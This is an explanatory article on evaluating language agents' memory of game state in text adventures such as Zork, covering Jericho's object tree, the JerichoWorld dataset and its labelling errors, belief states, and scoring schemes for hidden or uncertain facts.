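# Knowledge graphs as a test of world models in text adventure games

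## Text adventures and the state the player cannot see

A text adventure is a computer game played entirely in text. The program describes a place, the player types a command such as "go north" or "get lamp", and the program prints the result. Colossal Cave Adventure, from 1976, was the first well-known example. Zork, which four programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began a year later, became the most famous. Its player searches for treasure across hundreds of locations in the ruins of the Great Underground Empire.

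Zork was too large for early home computers, so its makers, who had by then founded Infocom, split it into Zork I, II and III. They wrote these for the Z-machine, a computer that exists only as a specification. An interpreter on each real computer imitates it, so the same game files still run today. Microsoft (2025) has put the source code of all three games under an open licence, so anyone can read how the program stores its world.

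A text adventure program keeps a complete record of where everything is and shows the player a small part of it at a time. This interests AI researchers because they can ask what a player has worked out so far and check the answer against the record.

### West of House

Zork I begins at West of House, an open field beside a white house with a boarded front door. The description ends with "There is a small mailbox here." and does not mention anything inside the mailbox. If the player types "open mailbox", the program prints "Opening the small mailbox reveals a leaflet." If the player then types "take leaflet", it prints "Taken." *Exploring Zork, Part 1* (2012), a historian's walk through the game, counts this among the most famous openings in gaming, and it is the running example here.

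In *Zork*, the mailbox is closed and has a leaflet inside before the player types anything. Dean Menezes's port of the original game to the authoring language Inform 7 shows this in nearly plain English. The code declares the mailbox "fixed in place, closed, and openable", and a few lines later it puts a leaflet inside.

The *full state* is everything the game program currently stores as true, whether or not the player has seen it. An *observation* is the text the game returns after a command. The *hidden state* is the part of the full state that no observation has shown yet. The leaflet is part of the hidden state on the first turn, until the first command reveals it.

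Much of the state in Zork is hidden from the player. In the living room of the white house, a rug covers a trap door, and the room's description doesn't mention the door until the player moves the rug. Underground, a thief roams and takes items the player has left behind, so a fact the player learned correctly can become false while they are elsewhere.

Researchers commonly add the replies to "look" and "inventory" to every observation, so that the agent always has a current description of the room and a list of what it carries. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) points out that even this may not reveal the full state. Jericho, the software through which most of this research plays the games, can read the game program's internal record of objects and its working memory, but a player can't.

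### The formal model

The standard mathematical description of such a situation is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research to artificial intelligence, with a robot lost in an office building as their example. Both *TextWorld* (2018), a framework that generates simple text games, and Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Fiction Games*, the paper that introduced Jericho, apply it to text adventures. It has these parts:

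- $S$ is the set of possible states. One state $s$ is one complete arrangement of the game: the player in the field, the mailbox closed, the leaflet inside it, the lantern on the trophy case, and so on for every object, door and creature.
- $A$ is the set of actions, here the commands. In Zork I a command can contain up to five words from a vocabulary of 697, which by the count of Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2021), in *Modeling Worlds in Text*, makes about $1.64 \times 10^{14}$ strings. Only a handful of them do anything in a given situation.
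- $T(s, a, s')$ is the transition function, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $O(s', a, o)$ is the probability that the player receives observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.
- $R(s, a)$ is the reward, in Zork the points for finding and storing treasures. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes early points count for more than late ones.

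"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the player receives the observation $o$ but never the state $s$.

Most text adventures are close to deterministic, so nearly every value of $T$ is 0 or 1. Hausknecht and colleagues list Zork I as one of the exceptions, since it contains some random events. In the mailbox turn, the mailbox is closed in the starting state $s_0$. When the player enters "open mailbox", the transition function changes that one fact from closed to open, which gives $s_1$. The observation function then produces the sentence about the leaflet. The leaflet hasn't moved, but the player now knows about it.

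### Belief states

What should a player who sees only observations carry from turn to turn? Kaelbling and colleagues' answer is a *belief state*: a probability for each possible full state, given the history of actions and observations. Write $b(s)$ for the probability that the belief state $b$ assigns to state $s$. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

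The sum is the probability of each new state, given the old belief and the action. Multiplying by $O$ then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Their own example is a corridor of four squares with a goal on the third. The other three look identical, and a robot is equally likely to start on any of them. It can move east or west, and each move works nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way. The starting belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). The robot moves east and doesn't see the goal. It would probably have reached the goal from the second square, so that starting point becomes much less likely, and the belief becomes (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After another move east, still without the goal, the belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The robot is now probably at the eastern end,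 although every square it has seen looked the same.

Zork's replies are mostly deterministic, so a player can update a belief by ruling out the worlds that could not have produced the reply. Suppose a new player thinks the mailbox is equally likely to be empty or to contain a leaflet. The opening description is the same either way, so rereading it doesn't change the odds. If the player types "open mailbox" and the reply mentions a leaflet, the probability that the mailbox was empty drops to zero. The command changes the world and also gives the player information about it, and Kaelbling and colleagues stress that in general every action does both to some degree.

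The belief state is the ideal against which to judge any other kind of memory because it is a *sufficient statistic* of the history. Once the player has computed it correctly, past commands and replies add no information about the current state. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) sets a related standard for language models in text environments. A model should reach the same internal state from two histories that read differently if the same futures follow from both, and it should discard details that no longer affect the future.

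The belief state for Zork is too large to write down, though. Twenty movable objects and a hundred rooms already allow $100^{20}$, or $10^{40}$, arrangements, before counting doors, lamps and thieves. Any practical memory has to approximate the belief state, and the obvious approximation is a single best guess at the true state. Kaelbling and colleagues judged this insufficient in general, because a lost player should do something about being lost, such as look for a landmark, and a single best guess does not record the player's uncertainty.

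### Two senses of "world model"

AI researchers often use the term "world model" for whatever an agent keeps in place of the full state. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term covers everything from learned simulators to systems that generate observations and actions together. For text adventures, one distinction matters most.

A world model can be a *record* of the current state, for example that the leaflet is in the mailbox, the player is holding the lantern and the grating is locked. It can also be a *predictor* of what an action will change, for example that opening a container will show its contents or that a key that fits will unlock a door. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) organises its survey of the field around a similar split, between representing the world and predicting its future. *TALES* (2025), a suite of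 text-game tests, uses the term "situated awareness" for having an accurate picture of the current state and "rule learning" for working out the environment's dynamics from feedback.

Much recent writing on language agents uses "world model" to mean only the predictor. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text world model as a function that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a description of the next state. Under that definition, a perfect map of Zork, including the location of every object, is only an input to the world model.

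A model that has read a lot of fiction and many game transcripts can predict quite well what happens when somebody opens a mailbox, and still lose track of where it dropped the lantern sixty turns ago. Agents that keep track of the state well but predict badly are less common, because keeping a record up to date takes some prediction. When a player types "drop leaflet" in the field, Zork prints only "Dropped," without naming the leaflet or the place. To record that the leaflet now lies at West of House, the player has to know what dropping does. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives an example from ordinary computing, where deleting a file can change the system's state and print nothing informative.

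The graph tests in the following sections mostly measure the agent's record of the world, by comparing it at some moment with the game's own. They always involve some prediction too, for the reason just given, and some test prediction directly. *Modeling Worlds in Text* defines its formal task as predicting the graph after an action from the text, the graph before the action and the action itself.

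### Triples and knowledge graphs

To compare two accounts of a world, a program needs both in the same form. The usual one is the *triple*, a single fact written as subject, relation and object. A *knowledge graph* is a set of triples. The name comes from the drawing one can make of them, with each thing as a point and each relation as a labelled arrow between two points. Here is the opening of Zork I:

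- (you, in, West of House)
- (mailbox, in, West of House)
- (front door, is, boarded)
- (mailbox, is, closed)
- (leaflet, in, mailbox)

The opening description directly supports the first three triples. It doesn't mention that the mailbox is closed, but most people would assume so. The leaflet triple is true in the program, but the player can't know it yet. A separate section covers whether it's fair to expect a player to know it.

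When the player opens the mailbox, (mailbox, is, open) replaces (mailbox, is, closed). The triple (leaflet, in, mailbox) was already in the game's graph and is now added to the player's. When the player takes the leaflet, (you, have, leaflet) replaces (leaflet, in, mailbox) in both graphs. Each turn thus deletes and adds only a few triples. Ammanabrolu and Riedl used this in a companion paper, *Learning Knowledge Graph-based World Models of Textual Environments* (2021), by training a system to predict only the changes from one graph to the next.

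A triple is either in the set or absent from it, so a knowledge graph in this format can't mark a fact as probable. It is therefore closer to the single best guess that Kaelbling and colleagues found inadequate than to a belief state. An agent can leave out a fact that it doubts, but a reader of the graph can't tell whether the agent doubted the fact or never considered it.

### Why the player needs a memory

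The simplest possible player reacts to the latest text and forgets the rest. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, such a player does the same thing in every place that looks the same, and in practice tends to get stuck in loops. Zork has places that look alike. *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (Jansen, 2021) reproduces an excerpt in which the player crosses two different places that are both named Forest and whose descriptions begin with the same sentence.

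A little further on in the same excerpt, the player reaches a clearing, moves a pile of leaves and uncovers a locked grating. There is no key in sight, so it makes sense to remember the grating and walk on. Ammanabrolu and Riedl describe the general pattern in *Modeling Worlds in Text*: a key in one location opens a chest in a different part of the map, and the player has to connect the two across everything that happened in between. Players draw maps for this reason, and Hausknecht and colleagues mention marking a locked chest on the map to find it again. Many steps can separate a lock from its key. According to *TALES*, the 54 human-written games in its Jericho portion take 87.2 steps on average to solve, compared with 13.7 for its ten small synthetic TextWorld games.

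The players in most recent studies are *language agents*, which are language models (systems trained to predict text) that choose commands in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model the latest observation, the model produces a command, the game executes it and returns a new observation, and the loop repeats. The agent's history is the opening description and every command and reply since. The model can access this history only through its prompt, the text it receives before it produces each command, so any information about earlier play has to be included there.

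One way to track the state is to paste the whole transcript into the model's prompt, which is called *in-context history*. This loses nothing as long as the transcript fits, but the transcript is a log of events, so the model has to work out the current state from it each time. If the player picks up the lantern from the trophy case, the earlier line that places it there stays in the transcript for the rest of the game, and a model that relies on that line will send the player back to an empty case.

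The other way is a *memory module*, a store outside the prompt that the agent writes to and retrieves from as it plays. The store may hold short notes, summaries or a knowledge graph. It keeps the prompt short, and it can hold the lantern's current position instead of every position it ever had. But the agent has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. An agent that saw the locked grating and wrote down only "explored the forest, found a clearing" will have no record of the grating to retrieve when it later picks up a key. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in small generated text games. One agent kept its full history in the prompt, and others used the memory systems Mem0, LangMem and A-MEM. The researchers then quizzed each agent on where things were.

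## How the true state is read out of a game and turned into a graph

A text adventure stores the state of its world as numbers in memory. Jericho reads these numbers, and the JerichoWorld dataset represents some of them as triples. Both steps lose information, and the conversion to triples also introduces errors that affect every score based on the triples.

### The object tree

Infocom designed the Z-machine around *objects*. An object can be a room, a thing, a character or the player, and each has a number. Inform's *The object table*, a chapter of the published Z-machine standard, lays out what the memory holds for each one. In the early versions of the machine an entry takes nine bytes:

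- Four bytes hold the *attributes*, 32 numbered flags that are each either on or off.
- Three bytes hold the numbers of three other objects: the *parent*, the *sibling* and the *child*.
- Two bytes point to a table with the object's short name and its *properties*, which are numbered values.

Later versions use 14 bytes and 48 flags, and allow 65,535 objects instead of 255.

The parent is whatever contains the object. The child is the first thing inside it, and the sibling is the next thing in the same container. The number 0 means "nothing". To list the contents of a room, a program goes to the room's child, then to that object's sibling, and so on until it reaches a 0. These links form the *object tree*. In the opening scene of Zork I, the relevant part looks like this:

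```
West of House
 ├─ player
 ├─ front door
 └─ small mailbox
     └─ leaflet
```

The *Object Tree* page of Jericho's documentation shows the player's entry in Zork I. The player is object 4, with the short name "cretin", parent 180, sibling 181 and child 0. The game starts at West of House, so object 180 must be that field. Object 181 is the next object in the field, and the child value of 0 means that the player is carrying nothing.

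"Open mailbox" only switches a flag on the mailbox and leaves the links unchanged. "Take leaflet" changes the links so that the leaflet's parent is the player, the player's child is the leaflet, and the mailbox's child is 0.

An object has only one parent, so the leaflet can't be in two places at once. The tree can still become inconsistent, because the standard makes each game responsible for preventing this. If a game's code moves a red box into a blue box and then the blue box into the red one, each box is inside the other and neither is in any room.

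The triples come mostly from following links in the object tree, which is how Ammanabrolu and Riedl define the relations in JerichoWorld. The player's parent gives (you, in, West of House), the room's other children give triples such as (mailbox, in, West of House), and the player's children give triples with the relation "have". The mailbox's child gives (leaflet, in, mailbox), which is in the tree whether the mailbox is open or closed.

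### Jericho's five aids

Hausknecht and colleagues built Jericho for agents that learn by trial and reward. It offers five kinds of help, which they call handicaps, and they ask researchers to state which ones an agent used.

- **A fixed random seed.** With the same seed, the chance events in Zork I come out the same way every time. Jericho's walkthrough for Zork I works only with the seed that comes with it.
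- **Saving and loading.** A program can copy the game's state and return to it later. According to Jericho's *Frotz Environment*, the copy includes the state of the random number generator as well as the memory. The example there is an agent that attacks the troll, loses its head, and goes back to the moment before.
- **Templates.** A template is a command with up to two blanks, such as "put _ in _". Zork I has 237 of them, and filling the blanks from its vocabulary gives about 115 million commands. That is still a huge number, but it is more than a million times smaller than the number of five-word strings.
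- **The object tree.** A program can read all of it, or just the player's location and inventory.
- **Change detection.** Jericho can check whether a command has changed the world.

The roaming thief in Zork I makes change detection harder because he can change the tree even when the player's command does nothing. Jericho therefore has an option to disconnect him from the tree.

Jericho can also condense the cleaned-up tree into a short code, so that a program can recognise a state it has been in before. In the documentation's example, the agent goes north from West of House, then west, and the code returns to its original value. This happens even though the agent has now seen the north side of the house, because the code describes only the world, not what the player has learned.

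An agent that can read the object tree doesn't need to remember anything in it, so researchers testing memory have to hide the tree from the agent and use it only for scoring.

### Finding the valid actions

A valid action is a command that the game accepts and that changes its state. Jericho finds these by trying commands out. At West of House the procedure goes like this:

1. Save the game.
2. List the things a command could refer to, using either the nouns in the room's description or the names in the object tree. Suppose these are the house, the door and the mailbox.
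3. Fill the blanks of every template with every combination of these nouns. With three nouns and 237 templates, this gives at most 2,133 commands, including "open house", "open door" and "open mailbox".
4. Run one of the commands in the actual game and check whether the world has changed.
5. If it has, add the command to the list.
6. Load the saved game and try the next command.

At the start of Zork I, Jericho returns "south", "open mailbox", "west" and "north" as valid actions. "Look" is a normal command in the game, but it isn't on the list because looking around changes nothing. "Take leaflet" isn't on the list either, because the mailbox is still closed.

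Many commands have the same effect, and JerichoWorld keeps only one command for each effect. It identifies an effect by a code that records which objects moved and which flags switched. When the player opens the kitchen window in Zork I, for example, the code records that flag 11 came on for object 235 and that nothing moved. The command stored beside that code is "open small", since "small" is one of the words the game accepts for the small window. "Open window" does the same thing, but a test that compares the wording would mark it wrong. A fairer test would run the predicted command and compare the codes.

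### What the tree leaves out

The documentation calls the result a "best-guess list", partly because some of the state lies outside the tree. The writable memory also contains variables and arrays, as Inform's *The Z-Machine* explains. A game might use a variable to store a dial's setting or the number of turns before a candle burns out. If a command changes only that variable, the tree stays the same, and Jericho can leave the command off the list. Hausknecht and colleagues describe such misses as rare but possible.

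A graph built from the tree misses the same facts. A saved game contains them, but only as numbers at memory addresses. To turn a number into a triple, somebody would have to work out what the game's author used that address for, separately for every game.

The links also don't record how locations connect. They show that the player is in the field and the leaflet is in the mailbox, but not that North of House is north of West of House. To include exits in the graph, one has to get them another way, for instance by recording where the player ends up after each move.

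A parent link is the same for "in" and "on", and for carrying something and wearing it. In a JerichoWorld sample from the game *reverb*, for example, the player has just put a pizza box on a counter, but the target graph contains (large pizza box, in, counter).

Attribute flags could supply some of the missing information, but the Z-machine identifies them only by number. The player's entry in Zork I, for example, lists attributes 7, 9, 14 and 30. Before a program can write (mailbox, is, open), someone has to find out which number means "open".

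### Building JerichoWorld

Ammanabrolu and Riedl released JerichoWorld in May 2021. They collected it by running a simple program that followed each game's walkthrough. A walkthrough shows only one way to win, so the program stopped along the way, tried some random valid actions, and returned to the walkthrough. This took it to places and situations that a winning player would skip.

Each sample consists of the state before a command, the command, the state after it, and the reward. A state contains the room description, the game's last reply, the inventory text, the valid actions and the target graph. It also lists the objects nearby and in the player's hands, with the descriptions that the game prints for them.

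The method of combining walkthroughs with random play came from Jericho-QA, an earlier dataset that Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues created in *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (2020). Jericho-QA has 278,120 question-answer pairs, with questions such as "Where am I located?", but it has neither full graphs nor valid actions.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 27 | 9 |
| Samples | 24,198 | 7,836 |
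| Average length of the text (tokens) | 133.30 | 118.92 |
| Average triples per graph | 9.74 | 8.71 |
| Average valid actions | 17.41 | 10.30 |

The graphs use 17 relations and 6,985 names for places, characters and objects. No game is in both the training and test sets, so a system that does well on the test games has to apply what it learned to worlds it has never seen. Zork I, one of the test games, supplies 886 samples.

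The games differ a lot in how many samples they supply and how large their graphs are. *Ludicorp* supplies 2,210 test samples, 28% of the total, so it strongly affects any average over samples. Graphs average 2.80 triples in the test game *detective* and 36.14 in the training game *acorncourt*, which is about collecting objects.

In the datasheet (a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made), Ammanabrolu and Riedl say that the samples lean towards states near the walkthroughs. A player following a walkthrough doesn't walk in circles or forget where objects are, so the dataset probably has few of the situations that a confused agent gets into, where its memory would matter most.

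### Inside the samples

Ammanabrolu and Riedl print one full sample in the body of their paper. It comes from *Zork: The Undiscovered Underground*, which Jericho abbreviates to *ztuu*. The player is in a grand anteroom named the Cultural Complex and has just put on a pair of razor-like gloves. The target graph has 20 triples:

| Kind of fact | Triples | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The player's location | 1 | (you, in, Cultural Complex) |
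| Things in the room | 3 | (sign, in, Cultural Complex) |
| Inventory | 8 | (you, have, brass lantern) |
| Attributes | 8 | (glasses, is, clothing), (sign, is, animate) |

The graph covers only the current room and what the player is carrying. It leaves out the exits to the north, east and south that the room description mentions, as well as the places the player visited earlier.

The location and inventory triples appear to use the short names stored in the game, while the attribute triples use words that the player can type. As a result, the graph contains (you, have, razor-like gloves) and (gloves, is, clothing), with nothing to connect the two names. The graph also places a "decoration" in the room. The description never uses that word, so a player could describe the room perfectly and still miss that triple. The game may use this one object for all the gargoyles, friezes and statues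 in the description.

The text and the graph also disagree about the gloves. The room description still places them in the room and the inventory text omits them, but the game's reply confirms that the player put them on, and the graph has the player holding them. The program may have collected the descriptions before the command and the graph after it. The other printed samples don't have this problem.

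In *9:05*, a game about getting ready for work, the player is in bed in a room with a telephone, a wallet, keys and a dresser. The target graph has only three triples: the player is in bed, has a gold watch and has some soiled clothing. It leaves out the room and the other objects, probably because of how the game's object tree is arranged. The player's parent in the tree is the bed, so a program that looks for the player's neighbours finds only things in the bed.

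In the *deephome* sample, the player has just solved a puzzle that opens a heavy door. The graph puts the door in the room but has no triple showing that it is now open, so it misses the main result of the command. It does contain (Kraxis, in, Secret Entrance), although Kraxis appears in the sample's text only in a letter the player is carrying, which ends by wishing the reader the peace of Kraxis.

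Some graphs include exits. In one Zork I sample, the walkthrough player has just walked east from North of House to Behind House, and the graph includes (Behind House, east, North House). None of the four samples printed in the paper comes right after a move between rooms, and none has an exit. The program therefore seems to record the player's latest move and then drop it, without building up a map.

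In this triple the new room comes first, so it reads as "Behind House is east of North House". Ammanabrolu and Riedl give the opposite order when they describe the hand-written rules of one of their baseline systems. Their example is (Behind House, east of, Forest), for a player who has walked east from Behind House into the forest. A system that followed that rule literally would get the exits backwards.

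### Signs and lanterns that are "animate"

In the standard library of Inform, a language used to write many later text adventures, "animate" marks a living creature. In the *ztuu* graph, the sign, the tunnel, the lantern and the sword are all labeled animate. Four of the 20 triples are therefore wrong, so a system that described the scene correctly could match at most 16.

Ammanabrolu and Riedl got the attributes by decompiling the games, which means converting the finished game files back into a form people can read. This works only where readable names for the flags can be recovered. According to the datasheet, some games have no such names, and the dataset leaves their attributes blank. Zork I seems to be one of these games, because the attribute lists for the egg, the window, the house and the path are all empty in the sample from behind the house. A system tested on Zork I therefore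 probably gets no credit for a triple such as (mailbox, is, closed), even though it is a natural part of a player's picture of the opening scene.

Wrong labels also appear outside *ztuu*. In *9:05*, the gold watch, the keys and the wallet are also labelled animate. In Jericho-QA, a sheet of paper in a police chief's office has the attributes "legible" and "animate" in one answer, and "room" and "animate" in another. Other attributes are correct, such as those marking the gloves and glasses in *ztuu* as clothing. A mismatch between flag numbers and names could produce this mixture, but neither paper explains it.

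Errors that repeat like this can do more harm than random ones, because a system can learn them. Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained an agent, Q\*BERT, partly on Jericho-QA, and they print the graph it built while playing Zork I. The graph marks the door, the mailbox, the windows, the path and the trees as animate. The question-answering part of the agent had not trained on Zork I, so it probably learned this error from other games.

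Ammanabrolu and Riedl left the datasheet's question about errors and noise in the dataset unanswered, and a handful of samples isn't enough to tell how common the wrong labels are. A researcher using JerichoWorld could reduce the problem by scoring the attribute triples separately from the location and inventory triples. The location and inventory triples have problems too, as the bed in *9:05* shows, but the ones that follow directly from parent links are much more reliable.

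### A local target and long-term memory

By the time the Zork I player reaches the back of the house, the walkthrough has taken them from West of House to the north side, along a forest path, up a tree to fetch a jewelled egg, and back down again. A player with a good memory could list five places, the routes between them, and the mailbox at the start. The target graph for that moment has four triples:

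- (you, in, Behind House)
- (you, have, jewel-encrusted egg)
- (Behind House, east, North House)
- (golden clockwork canary, in, jewel-encrusted egg)

Each target graph covers only the player's surroundings, so this one leaves out the mailbox, the tree and West of House. The target therefore doesn't grow as the player explores, and Zork I graphs average 6.46 triples over the whole game.

A system can get most of such a graph from the latest text, because the room description and the inventory give the location, the objects and what the player is carrying. In the formal task the system also receives the graph from one step earlier, which could help with the exit and the canary. A high score on JerichoWorld would therefore show that a system can read a scene and update a small record by one step, but it would be very little evidence of whether the system remembers something from sixty turns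 ago.

Even a local target can depend on old information. Suppose the player puts the lantern in the mailbox, closes it, explores the forest and comes back. The room description mentions only the mailbox, but the object tree still has the lantern inside it, and so would a graph that follows the tree. The previous graph doesn't help, because it describes the forest. An agent that had played the whole game could get the triple right from memory, but a system doing the JerichoWorld task can only guess, because its input doesn't go back that far.

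Scoring an agent's long-term graph against these targets can also count correct facts as errors. If an agent standing behind the house has recorded (mailbox, in, West of House), the triple is right but would be marked wrong because it isn't in the target. A researcher would have to use a larger target or cut the agent's graph down to the current room, which removes the part that shows long-term memory.

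The target graph can also be larger. In TextWorld KG, a dataset of generated games about cooking a meal in a modern house, it covers what the agent has observed so far, according to Papers with Code's *TextWorld KG* entry. Jericho could provide something similar for Zork I, because it can replay a game command by command and list every object at each step, including those in rooms the player left long ago. That list also includes objects the player has never seen, so the researcher would still have to decide which of those facts the player could know.

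## What the game knows and what the player could know

If a researcher uses the object tree as the answer key, a player at West of House who reports the field and the mailbox but not the hidden leaflet has missed a fact. The researcher could use a different answer key, and that choice determines what the test measures.

### Three possible targets

One possible answer key is the full state, which contains every fact the program stores. Another is the belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible full state. The *knowable state* lies between them and is the set of facts supported by the player's history of commands and observations.

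The belief state covers whole worlds, but it also gives a probability for any single fact $f$. One adds up the probabilities of all the states in which the fact is true:

$$\Pr(f \mid h) = \sum_{s \,:\, f \in s} b(s)$$

Here $h$ is the player's history. Read strictly, the knowable state contains exactly the facts for which this sum is 1.

Take again the new player who thinks the mailbox is equally likely to be empty or to contain a leaflet:

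| Moment and fact | Full state | Knowable state | Belief state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: (mailbox, in, West of House) | true | included | 1 |
| Before: (leaflet, in, mailbox) | true | absent | 0.5 |
| After "open mailbox": (mailbox, is, open) | true | included | 1 |
| After "open mailbox": (leaflet, in, mailbox) | true | included | 1 |

Once the mailbox is open, the three targets agree. But a graph made from the full state already contained the leaflet, so it doesn't show that the player has discovered it. In JerichoWorld, the Zork I graphs seem to lack attributes, so the target probably doesn't change at all when the player opens the mailbox.

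### The sword in the locked chest

Ammanabrolu and Riedl discuss this problem with an example of their own. The game prints "You see a locked chest in front of you in the cellar." The target graph has four triples:

- (you, in, Cellar)
- (chest, in, cellar)
- (chest, is, lockable)
- (sword, in, chest)

The text supports the first three triples but doesn't mention a sword. Some of the tested systems build a graph by copying phrases from the text, so they can never produce the fourth triple. A system that writes the graph itself, after training on many target graphs, could in principle fill it in. Ammanabrolu and Riedl count this as an advantage, and they see inferring the world's state by common sense, instead of extracting it from the text, as a promising direction for future work.

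A good argument for this view is that people expect mail in mailboxes and valuables in locked chests, and a player without such expectations would have little reason to look for a key. A belief state needs expectations too, because it has to start with probabilities before the first observation.

The objection is that common sense suggests only "something valuable", and the chest could just as well contain gold, a map or nothing. Graph tests commonly use F1, which combines the share of predicted triples that are right with the share of target triples that the system predicted. A system that lists only the three supported triples scores 0.86. If it adds the sword, it scores 1. If it adds gold instead, it scores 0.75. So guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has a better than 3 in 7 chance of being right, and a system that correctly leaves the contents open cannot get a perfect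 score.

A model that read a walkthrough of the game during training will also get the sword right, without inferring anything. It will get the same score as a model that reasoned well or one that got lucky.

In the formal task, the system receives the correct graph from the previous turn, which contains some of the hidden facts. If the player was already in the cellar on that turn, the graph includes the sword, and the system only has to copy it. The system has to guess only on the turn when the player enters the cellar.

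Both sides have a point, and they disagree more than they need to because a triple is either in the graph or absent from it. A player could reasonably give the sword a probability of 0.1 and the existence of some treasure a probability of 0.7, but the graph can't record either number.

### The thief, the mailbox and the window

A hidden object in a container is a fairly easy case, because the player has never seen it. It is harder to say what a player knows about things that may have changed since the player last saw them. Suppose a player of Zork I leaves the mailbox open, walks past the closed kitchen window without trying it, and later drops a valuable painting in an underground room. Thirty turns later, somebody asks about all three.

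| Question | Ideal answer | Against the full state | Against the knowable state | Against the belief state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the painting? | Probably where I left it, unless the thief has it | Right or wrong, depending on the thief | Right: the player knows only where it was | Right if the probability is reasonable |
| Is the mailbox open? | Yes | Right | Right, if the test assumes that things stay put | Right, with a probability near 1 |
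| Will the window open? | I haven't tried it | No credit | Right | An even guess, or better if other windows have opened |

According to the in-game help of *Dungeon*, a Fortran version of the original Zork held in the IF Archive, the thief takes only things the player has already seen. He prefers valuables and occasionally throws away what he doesn't like. If Zork I follows the same rule, he moves only objects the player could remember, so an agent that remembers more has more facts that can become outdated.

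Suppose the thief has a 1% chance of taking the painting on each turn. After thirty turns, the player should be about 74% sure that it is still there, since $0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$. A player who had read the source code could do better. In the forum thread *Let's play Zork + Colossal Cave Adventure*, one player reports that the thief jumps through the rooms in a fixed order and doesn't use the passages. Even with Jericho's fixed random seed, which makes the thief's moves repeatable, a player who has only the game's text can't know where the painting is.

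The strict definition of the knowable state would exclude the fact that the mailbox is open, because no observation has confirmed it for thirty turns and its probability is slightly below 1. It would also exclude nearly everything else outside the current room, which would make the target useless for testing memory. A workable definition has to assume by default that things stay as the player last saw them unless the history gives a reason to think otherwise. This default works for the mailbox, since according to the help text nobody has ever seen the thief in daylight, but it doesn't work for the painting once the player has met the thief.

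The window is different because the player can test whether it opens at any time. In PR-IF's *Transcript*, which records a session with a version of Zork written in Inform, the player types "west" behind the house and learns that the window is closed. The player then opens it "with great effort" and climbs in. Before that attempt, "I haven't tried it" is the best answer, and it is useful because it identifies what to do next. An agent that guesses correctly and records that the window opens looks better informed, but it has no record that the window still needs testing.

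### Three ways to change the scoring

To remove facts that the player couldn't have known, a program can replay the game, track what the text has revealed, and delete everything else from the target. The quiz benchmarks T2QBench and EMemBench use rules of this kind to choose their questions. For graphs, the researcher also has to decide how to score correct guesses, such as a player writing (leaflet, in, mailbox) on the first turn. An ordinary F1 score counts this guess as an error if the triple is missing from the target. One solution is to ignore true guesses about unseen things and penalise false ones, so that guessing never gains points.

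Another option is to **accept "unknown" as an answer**. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose a framework in which every claim is true, false or unknown relative to a specified world. They discuss the view that language models make things up partly because their training marks answers only as right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know". They agree that letting models abstain helps, but note that a web agent that has missed the Submit button on a page can honestly say it is unsure how to continue and still be unable to complete the task. A test that accepts "unknown" also needs plenty of questions that a careful player could answer, because otherwise an agent could do well by answering "unknown" to everything.

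The third option is to **ask for probabilities**. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A player who gives a probability of 0.74 that the painting is still there averages 0.19 over many games, while a player who is certain of it averages 0.26. No other answer scores better on average than the true probability, so a player does best by reporting its honest estimate.

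When a model gives probabilities, they can be scored against the full game state, so nobody has to decide which facts the player could have known. But the score from a single game is weak evidence, because one theft can make a sensible answer look bad. Separate probabilities for each fact also leave out how the facts depend on each other. For example, if the thief took the painting, he probably also took the jewels lying next to it. And a model that remembers Zork from its training data will still give a probability near 1 that the leaflet is in the mailbox on the first turn, and get an excellent score.

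### Separating the world from the view

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, turned the 2025 framework into a benchmark. It specifies three things separately:

- a *reference world*, which is the full state together with its history and rules
- a *view function*, which determines what part of that world the model sees
- a *conflict policy*, which settles what counts as true when sources disagree, for example that the agent's own observations outrank a signpost

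Researchers can therefore hide a room or add a misleading sign while the world stays the same. The benchmark uses grid worlds, chess and recorded terminal sessions, not text adventures, but several of its grid levels match the cases above. In "Fog of War", a notice board describes four sealed rooms that the agent never sees. In "Return Visit", the agent tours five zones and comes back to the first, which has changed since.

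"River Field" adds a kind of outdated fact that a player can correct. A river carries objects east at a fixed speed, while a notice board lists their starting positions. After six steps the board is wrong, but a player who knows the speed can work out where the objects are. The current positions are part of the knowable state, although no observation has shown them. Liu and colleagues found that models tended to repeat the listed positions instead of calculating the current ones.

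In the grid worlds, the strongest models handled questions about uncertainty well, and GPT-5.5 got only 0.1% of them wrong. In the terminal sessions, the lowest error rate on such questions among 13 models was 23.1%, shared by GPT-5.5 and o3. GPT-5.5's error rate in every other terminal category was at most 2.8%. Liu and colleagues conclude that it is much harder for models to answer "cannot determine" in realistic settings. This conclusion may be too specific, because in both terminal examples they print, the right answer to the uncertainty question is that the record contradicts the claim. Some of the errors may therefore come from misreading available evidence.

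The framework also doesn't fully solve the problem of the sword. Under the 2025 definition, a model hallucinates only if it makes a claim that is false in the reference world, so a model that invents a sword and happens to be right hasn't hallucinated. The benchmark catches such guesses only where its designers wrote a question whose correct answer is "can't determine".

### Agents that keep graded beliefs

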